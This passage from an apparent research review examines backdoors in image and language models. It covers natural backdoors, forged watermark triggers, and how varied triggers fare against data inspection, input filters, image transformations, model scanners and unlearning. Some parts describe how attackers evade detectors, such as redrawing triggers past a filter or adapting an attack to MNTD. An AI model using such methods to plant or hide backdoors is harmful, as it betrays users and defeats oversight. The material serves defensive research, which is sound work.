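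Searches for universal triggers also need clean models as a control. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a single fixed patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.8% of the validation images to one class. The patches in the study by Sun and colleagues were almost twice as large. Their method found nothing comparable in clean models, but a more powerful search might have.

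### Counterfeit watermarks

A dataset's owner can also plant a backdoor as a watermark. If someone trains a model on the data without permission, the owner can show that the model responds to a secret trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, asked whether the accused party could produce a different trigger that works equally well, which would cast doubt on the owner's claim.

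A generator was trained using both the suspect model and a clean one. It had to produce a new pattern that made the suspect model behave as it did with the owner's trigger but left the clean model's answers unchanged. The tests covered eight triggers, two datasets and two network designs. The forged patterns worked on 86.9% to 100% of images, and the original triggers on 81.0% to 100%. In one case, the forged pattern was clearly better than the original, at 86.9% against 81.0%.

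Unlike the alternatives in the 2026 paper, a forged pattern works on many images. The researchers report that clean models ignored it, but the clean-model figures look odd. In almost every case, the target class's probability changes by the same amount, to two significant digits, for the forged and original patterns. The change also stays the same across three versions of the generator, which should have produced different patterns. Different triggers would rarely match this closely, so these figures may not be independent measurements.

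Li, Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that if the accused party has found a pattern to which the model responds exactly as it does to the original, a test based only on the model's responses can't distinguish the two. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and it doesn't establish that such forgeries exist. The evidence for them comes from the experiments, which show similar success rates rather than identical responses.

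In one part of the study, the researchers trained a version of the generator without using the suspect model. Its patterns worked on at most 2% of images, while patterns fitted to the same models worked on at least 86.9%. So the backdoored models didn't respond to just any pattern such a generator might produce.

### From a successful search to a family

Searching for triggers and testing a family of triggers measure different quantities. Let $\delta$ be an image change within the limit $\varepsilon$, and let $Q$ be a family of such changes that a person can describe in advance, such as green squares.

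$$\underbrace{\Pr_x\big[\exists\,\delta:\ f(x+\delta)=t\big]}_{\text{a change for each image}} \;\geq\; \underbrace{\max_{\delta}\,\Pr_x\big[f(x+\delta)=t\big]}_{\text{the best single change}} \;\geq\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\,\Pr_x\big[f(x+\delta)=t\big]}_{\text{a typical family member}}$$

The first quantity can be 100% while the last is close to zero. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by at most 8 grey levels, it has up to 17 possible settings, which gives about $10^{3780}$ possible changes to the image. A search on one image succeeds if it finds just one that works. The changes that work for a cat and for a truck may have nothing recognisable in common, and possibly neither would work on a second cat.

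*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* estimates how often individual images have an alternative trigger and leaves universal triggers to future work. Qiao and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Li, Liu and colleagues found single patterns that work on many images, which are closer to universal triggers. The margin argument behind *Lilith* can explain both results, since it requires only that an image's representation stay on the target class's side of the decision boundary.

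To show that the discovered triggers form a family, researchers would have to describe what they share, make new ones from that description without consulting the model, and measure how many work. The solid squares in the study by Sun and colleagues come closest, because anyone can make a square of a given colour. However, the researchers chose the colour from the model's adversarial examples, and they didn't report results for squares in similar colours. Testing such squares, with equally bright squares in unrelated colours as a control, would show whether the backdoor responds to a colour or to any bright square.

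## What generalisation means for hiding and detecting a backdoor

If a backdoor responds to any bright square, the attacker has more triggers to choose from, but a defender searching for triggers also has more to find. Whether responding to more triggers makes a backdoor harder to detect depends on what the defender inspects.

Stealth can mean four things. The poisoned examples may look normal to someone checking the training data. The triggered inputs may pass a filter while the model is in use. The trained model may pass a scan for backdoors. And the backdoor may stay inactive on ordinary inputs, so nobody discovers it by accident. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks, makes part of this distinction by separating how well triggered inputs blend in from how closely the model matches an untampered one on clean inputs. It also reports that more transparent triggers tend to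 be less effective, especially on complex data.

### Checking the training data

When every poisoned image carries the same patch, finding one can expose the rest. Salem and colleagues explain that a defender with a single triggered image could extract the patch, use it to build a new dataset and retrain the model to ignore it. Training on a broad family of random patches helps the attacker by making this harder, because no two poisoned images share a pattern.

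Varying the patches doesn't hide false labels, though. Someone who sees a photograph of a truck labelled "deer" can flag it without noticing the patch. The patches also share properties such as high contrast, which a statistical check could detect.

The attacker may also need more poisoned data. Salem and colleagues' class-specific attack used 30% poisoned data, which Koffas and colleagues call unrealistic. The attacker controlled the training in those experiments, so the 10% needed with a generator trained beforehand is a fairer estimate for an attacker who can only poison someone else's data.

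Suppose an inspector checks 20 examples at random and recognises any that are poisoned. With a poisoning rate of $p$, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

This gives 88% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 4% at a rate of 0.2%, which Koffas and colleagues used for a fixed patch.

The attack in *Lilith* avoids this drawback because its training data contain only the anchor. But every poisoned example repeats the anchor, so the unseen triggers don't help hide the poisoning. Feng and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method that looks for poisoned examples among the outliers in a model's representations, and found little separation between poisoned and clean examples. The anchor must explain that result, since the other triggers weren't in the training data.

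### Filtering inputs while the model is in use

A broad family of triggers helps the attacker most clearly against a filter that blocks one known trigger, because the attacker can switch to another. Salem and colleagues add that an attacker can keep drawing new triggers for the same image until one gets through. If a filter catches 90% of triggered inputs and its errors are independent, it has only a 35% chance of catching ten attempts in a row. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since triggers from one family share the properties that the filter detects. A defender who logs rejected inputs could also notice the repeated attempts.

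A backdoor that responds to altered versions of its trigger should be easier to catch with a filter that tests how the model reacts to changes in the input. STRIP, one such filter, blends each input with several clean images and records the model's predictions. Predictions for a clean input vary from blend to blend, but a trigger that still works after blending keeps producing the target class.

Salem and colleagues nevertheless found that STRIP could not reliably separate triggered images from clean ones for some target classes. They had adjusted the triggers for this test, and the problem was limited to those classes, so the result doesn't show that varied triggers defeat STRIP in general.

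Feng and colleagues also found a strong overlap with STRIP. Three other detectors had near-chance accuracy and missed most triggered inputs. Two, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, check whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values or the model's parameters are scaled. The third, Beatrix, looks for unusual statistics in the model's internal features. *Lilith*'s triggers are faint as well as varied, and either property could explain these failures. Comparing the detectors' performance on the anchor and on the unseen triggers would help separate the effects of the two properties.

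### Changing the image before classification

A defender can exploit a backdoor's narrowness without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues proposed transforming every image before the model classifies it, so that a trigger no longer appears where it did in training. In one version, they shrank a 32-by-32-pixel image to 28 by 28 and placed it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The smaller image can sit in 25 positions, and only one of them keeps a trigger patch from the image's bottom right corner in the bottom right corner of the background.

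This cut ASR to between 1.5% and 4.8% for three attacks on two networks. Clean accuracy fell by about two to four percentage points. Shrinking by only two pixels was much less reliable and left an ASR of up to 67.1%.

Salem and colleagues tested similar treatments on their varied patches. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10. The fixed-patch figures come from Li and colleagues' VGG-19 network, except the Februus figure, which comes from Salem and colleagues.

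| Treatment of the image | Fixed patch | Random patches | Class-specific generated patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirroring | 1.1% | 93.4% | 88.6% |
| Small random shift | 1.6% | 89.2% | 73.2% |
| Rebuilding by an autoencoder | 2.1% | No result | About 75% |
| Februus | 0.25% | 80.5% | 72% |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One trained only on clean images tends to lose unfamiliar details such as a trigger. Februus finds the region that most influenced the prediction, removes it and fills the gap with plausible content.

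The differences are large, but the two groups used different procedures. The shift in the table means shrinking and padding for the fixed patch, but padding and cropping for the others. Mirroring may also have been an easy test for the varied patches, because if their trained positions were mirror images of one another, it would only have moved a patch from one trained position to another.

The Februus result is harder to explain. Salem and colleagues' attention maps show the models focusing on the patches, so Februus should have been able to find them. It may have removed only part of each patch and left enough to activate a tolerant backdoor, but the experiment doesn't test this.

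Li and colleagues showed that the defence depends on the backdoor being narrow. When they trained the model on poisoned images that had been randomly mirrored and shifted, the ASR was still 91% to 100% after the same four-pixel treatment. The defence used the kinds of transformation that the model had been trained on, so an unfamiliar transformation might have worked better.

### Scanning the trained model

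A broad family of triggers should help a defender who scans the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, gives a mathematical argument for this. According to the argument, a backdoor is harder to detect when the distribution that the backdoored model has in effect learned is closer to the distribution of inputs and labels in the ordinary task.

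Their measure is the total variation distance, $d$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $p$ be the probability of an input that activates the backdoor under the ordinary distribution, and $q$ its probability under the backdoor distribution. Let $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, measure how much the two distributions differ within that set of inputs. When the backdoor distribution gives activating inputs enough extra weight, the theorem in Reese and colleagues is equivalent to

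$$q-(1-\Delta)p \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; q$$

For an unusual trigger, $p$ is close to zero, so the distance is almost equal to $q$. If activating inputs make up 1% of the backdoor distribution, the distance is about 1%. If the model also responds to altered versions of the trigger, and these raise the share to 3%, the distance rises to about 3%.

Reese and colleagues use "robust inputs" to mean inputs on which a slightly altered trigger still works. They say that such inputs enlarge the set of images on which the trigger is effective. This is a little loose, because if a trigger already works on every image, that set cannot grow. The number of triggered versions of each image grows instead. The bound rises either way, since $q$ covers every activating input.

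Attackers can also make a backdoor respond more narrowly, which reduces the set of activating inputs.

The theorem concerns the distance between two distributions, not the success rate of any particular scanner, but several scanners do seem to benefit from tolerant backdoors. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested models with polygon triggers and found that a random colour had a more than 50% chance of producing a noticeable response, which was enough to set a threshold between poisoned and clean models. In an example from *TABOR* (2019), a scan recovered a trigger that covered the planted one but was larger. This poor reconstruction still correctly revealed the backdoor.

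Narrow backdoors are harder to scan for. Reese and colleagues describe object-detection models in which the recovered triggers often had an attack success rate of only 50% to 70%. Patches computed for clean models can also succeed more than 50% of the time, so the success rate alone doesn't identify a planted backdoor. ODSCAN, a scanner built for this problem, restricts its search to polygons and uses the model's confidence. Its average accuracy was 94% on 594 models, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. Knowing the trigger family probably helped, though ODSCAN differs from the other scanners in several ways.

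Two scanners, ABS and Neural Cleanse, classified all of Salem and colleagues' models with varied triggers as clean. Salem and colleagues give two possible reasons, the variety of the triggers and the fact that every class was a target. The first would count against the idea that breadth helps a scanner. The second could also explain Neural Cleanse's failure, because it looks for a class that needs an unusually small trigger. If one class needs 10 pixels and the other nine need 100, the first stands out, but if all ten need 10 pixels, none does. Testing varied triggers with one target class, and fixed triggers with ten, would separate the two explanations.

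A third scanner, MNTD, gave a different result. It trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to score new ones. The average score fell from 67.08 for fixed triggers to between 0.54 and 3.05 for the three attacks with varied triggers. At the default threshold, 98%, 74% and 98% of the 50 trained classifiers still detected the backdoored models, although Salem and colleagues present the lower scores as evidence of stealth. When they adapted one attack to MNTD, only one of the 50 classifiers detected it. The adaptation therefore did far more to hide the backdoor than varied triggers alone.

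A set of unrelated triggers may also be harder to scan for than a single wide neighbourhood of similar triggers. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion is more difficult when several triggers share a target class.

### Staying inactive on ordinary inputs

Broad generalisation is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to avoid accidental activation. Ordinary photographs will activate a backdoor that responds to any bright patch in a corner more often than one that needs nine exact pixels. Reese and colleagues use the term "side-effect inputs" for inputs that don't contain the trigger but whose output changes anyway. These inputs also increase the distance in their theorem.

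Clean accuracy is a poor test for such accidents. If one ordinary input in 100,000 activates the backdoor, a model that processes a million inputs a day will make about ten such errors daily. But a test set of 10,000 images has only about a 10% chance of containing an activating input, and a single error would barely change the accuracy.

Ordinary training limits the problem by penalising the model whenever a correctly labelled clean image activates the backdoor, but it can't do this for features that are rare in the training data. For example, a backdoor that responds to corner patches might cause no errors on the original photographs but many on a new collection with logos in the corners. A useful test would count the clean images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, and compare that count with an unpoisoned model's.

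The comparison is necessary because clean models can have natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a clean model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds.

### Cleaning inputs or repairing the model

If the triggers in a family share a region of the model's representation but no pixel pattern, a defence that changes the representation should work better than one that cleans the image. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Methods that cleaned the input reduced clean accuracy only slightly but generally left a higher ASR for the unseen triggers. DBD, SSL-Cleanse and FST, which change the model's features or break the link between trigger and label, reduced the ASR further, often with a larger loss of clean accuracy.

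These methods also reduce clean accuracy more, so they may have changed the models more in general, and part of the benefit may come from that rather than from the representation. Comparing defences at the same loss of clean accuracy would be fairer.

TrojAI combined both effects of a defence in one measure, which it calls fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

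Here Acc is clean accuracy. Applied to Li and colleagues' VGG-19 results for a fixed patch, the formula gives 0.98 for mirroring and 0.94 for shrinking by four pixels. For their symmetrical trigger, mirroring scores about zero and shrinking scores 0.92. A method with high fidelity on one trigger can therefore fail completely on another, so a fair evaluation would also report the score for unseen triggers.

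Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains unsolved. The programme's methods could weaken one, but defenders couldn't be certain that nothing was left.

### Unlearning one backdoor in a language model

In a more hopeful result, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that training a language model to ignore one trigger can also disable backdoors with other triggers.

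They studied six models, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors:

- Two switched the output to French or German.
- Two made the text positive or negative.
- Two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Two changed the text to upper or lower case.

Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words. For Qwen and Llama, the researchers planted all eight backdoors by continuing the models' training for 50 steps, poisoning 1% of the examples for each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had planted its two language-switching backdoors during the original training, so the researchers added only the other six. In some models, the training failed to implant a few of the backdoors.

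The researchers trained the model for another 20 steps to remove a backdoor. In 1% of the examples, the trigger appeared in the middle of a text and the original text continued after it. A control model received the same training without any triggers. They then added each trigger to 1,000 new texts and checked the next 25 tokens for the planted behaviour.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The control training had no effect on the backdoors, so the model hadn't just forgotten them while training on ordinary text. General damage doesn't explain the suppression either, because after the eight removals the model scored 62.1% to 62.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.8% for the control.

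The effect also occurred between backdoors added at different stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language-switching backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both language-switching backdoors. This last result is the closest they came to testing their proposed defence, in which a defender plants a known backdoor and then removes it in the hope of disabling an unknown one.

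Fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception. Removing other backdoors hardly affected them, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had some effect on the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. A fixed sentence may also be easier to learn, so its backdoor would be stronger and need more training to remove.

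### Why some removals carry over

Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the models internally. For every attention head and every other main component, they measured how far its activations moved on texts containing a given trigger. This produced a list of distances for each removal. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance or CASD, adds up the differences between two lists:

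$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average distance that component $\ell$ moves during removal $i$. Suppose a model has three components, and removing French moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing German moves them by 0.35, 0.1 and 0.25 on the same texts, the CASD between French and German is 0.10. If removing "Bob" moves them by 0.05, 0.1 and 0, the CASD between French and "Bob" is 0.65.

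A backdoor's remaining ASR was usually low when another removal produced a similar list of distances. The average rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 for the four Qwen and Llama models and 0.721 for the larger Gaperon model, where 1 would mean that the two quantities always rise together. The ASR tended to stay high until the CASD crossed a threshold, then fall sharply.

This doesn't establish that similar internal changes cause the other backdoor to disappear. Once a removal has suppressed the French backdoor, the model continues the text in English, as it does after direct removal, so its activations should look similar in both cases. The correlations also combine successive steps of the same training runs, so the points aren't independent. And CASD compares only how far each component moves, so it would treat two removals as identical even if they moved a component the same distance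 in opposite directions.

The shared form of the triggers suggests a simpler explanation, which Bouger and colleagues also raise. A model trained to ignore three rare words might learn to ignore any such group of words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and usually survived.

In one further test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, so some transfer can occur between different forms of trigger. They tested only one such pair and note that other pairs might show more transfer.

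### Comparison with image models

These results seem to conflict with *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, which found alternative triggers in image models after defences had disabled the planted one. There is evidence from both text and image models against model type as the explanation. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that text models may still depend on a trigger after unlearning has weakened the original attack, or that the dependence may shift to another trigger. In image models, Li and colleagues found that even one round of further training could reactivate a backdoor they had removed by pruning neurons. Bouger and colleagues' control training would not reveal such reactivation, because it came before any removal.

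The two studies also used different tests. Bouger and colleagues tested a fixed list of triggers they knew in advance, each for a different behaviour. The image study searched for a separate change for each image, which is much more likely to succeed, even on a clean model.

In their image experiments, Qiao, Yang and Li retrained a model to ignore one recovered patch and then tested it with the planted patch, which allows a closer comparison.

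| Test after removal | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| A known, fixed trigger | Often suppressed, but fixed sentences usually survive | The planted patch sometimes keeps an ASR above 51% |
| A search for new triggers | No result found | The search succeeds on most images |

Results with fixed triggers are mixed for both kinds of model, so much of the apparent conflict probably comes from the search. Trigger type may explain some of the rest. Apart from the emojis, Bouger and colleagues' triggers were all short groups of rare words, while a patch can vary in colour, position and arrangement. The behaviour the trigger produces also matters, as the fixed sentences show.

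The missing test is to search the repaired language models for other phrases that still switch the output to French. Running the same search on a model that never had the backdoor would show how many of those phrases work because of the backdoor. For images, the equivalent would be to plant several patches with different target classes, remove one and test whether the others still work.
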